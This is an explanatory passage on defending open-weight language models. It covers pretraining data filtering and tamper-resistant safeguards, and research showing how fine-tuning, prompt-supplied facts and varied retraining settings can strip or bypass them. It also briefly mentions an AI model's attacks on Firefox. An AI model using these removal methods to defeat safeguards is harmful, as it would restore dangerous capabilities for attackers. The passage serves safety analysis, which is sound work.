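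A closer equivalent of the X-ray machine is a model trained without the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to build one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents in a large collection of training text, then used a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. They then tested the models on less sensitive questions, as a stand-in for knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

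The filtered models had much less knowledge of this material and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to train the missing material into them. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that other researchers had added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

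That is a strong result, but 300 million tokens is a small amount of training. By the usual estimate, it takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A data-centre chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second could finish in about nine hours, so computing power would not stop an attacker from going well beyond the tested amount. Collecting enough good text on the subject might be harder, particularly for a novice who doesn't know what to look for.

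Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the models could then use it. An attacker could supply that information by connecting the model to a search engine or giving it scientific papers. Filtering therefore helps most when the dangerous facts are hard to find. It is unclear how well it would work with much larger models, which might infer some of the missing facts from the science left in their training data.

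Filtering suits some dangers better than others. Most chatbot users will never miss detailed knowledge of how to enhance a virus. But writing good software requires understanding how software fails, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox began with reading ordinary code. A developer who removed everything useful to a hacker would probably have a poor programming model, and would lose customers to a company that kept the material.

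### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Other researchers leave the knowledge in but try to make the safeguards hard to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate an attacker during training. They repeatedly retrain a copy of the model on harmful material, see how well that works, and adjust the original weights so that the next attack will work less well. In simplified form, they look for weights θ that minimise

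E(θ) + λ × H(attack(θ))

E is the model's error on ordinary tasks, and H is how well it performs harmful tasks after the simulated attack. The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance. In their tests, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining that would have removed a normal model's refusals.

The weakness is that the developer has to guess what attackers will do. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings or a different random seed, could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. An attacker with a private copy can keep trying variations until one works, and the developer will never see the failed attempts and can't repair the copy.

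A safeguard with this weakness could still stop people who only know how to run a ready-made program, until someone more skilled removed the safeguard and posted the altered model for anyone to download.

Developers have to apply both approaches before the weights get out, because neither changes the copies that people already have. Both also suit published models better than stolen ones. A developer that plans to publish a model has good reason to leave out knowledge of dangerous viruses, but one that keeps its weights private may want to include that knowledge for approved medical researchers. It could train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for the researchers, but the unfiltered model would then be the one most worth stealing.
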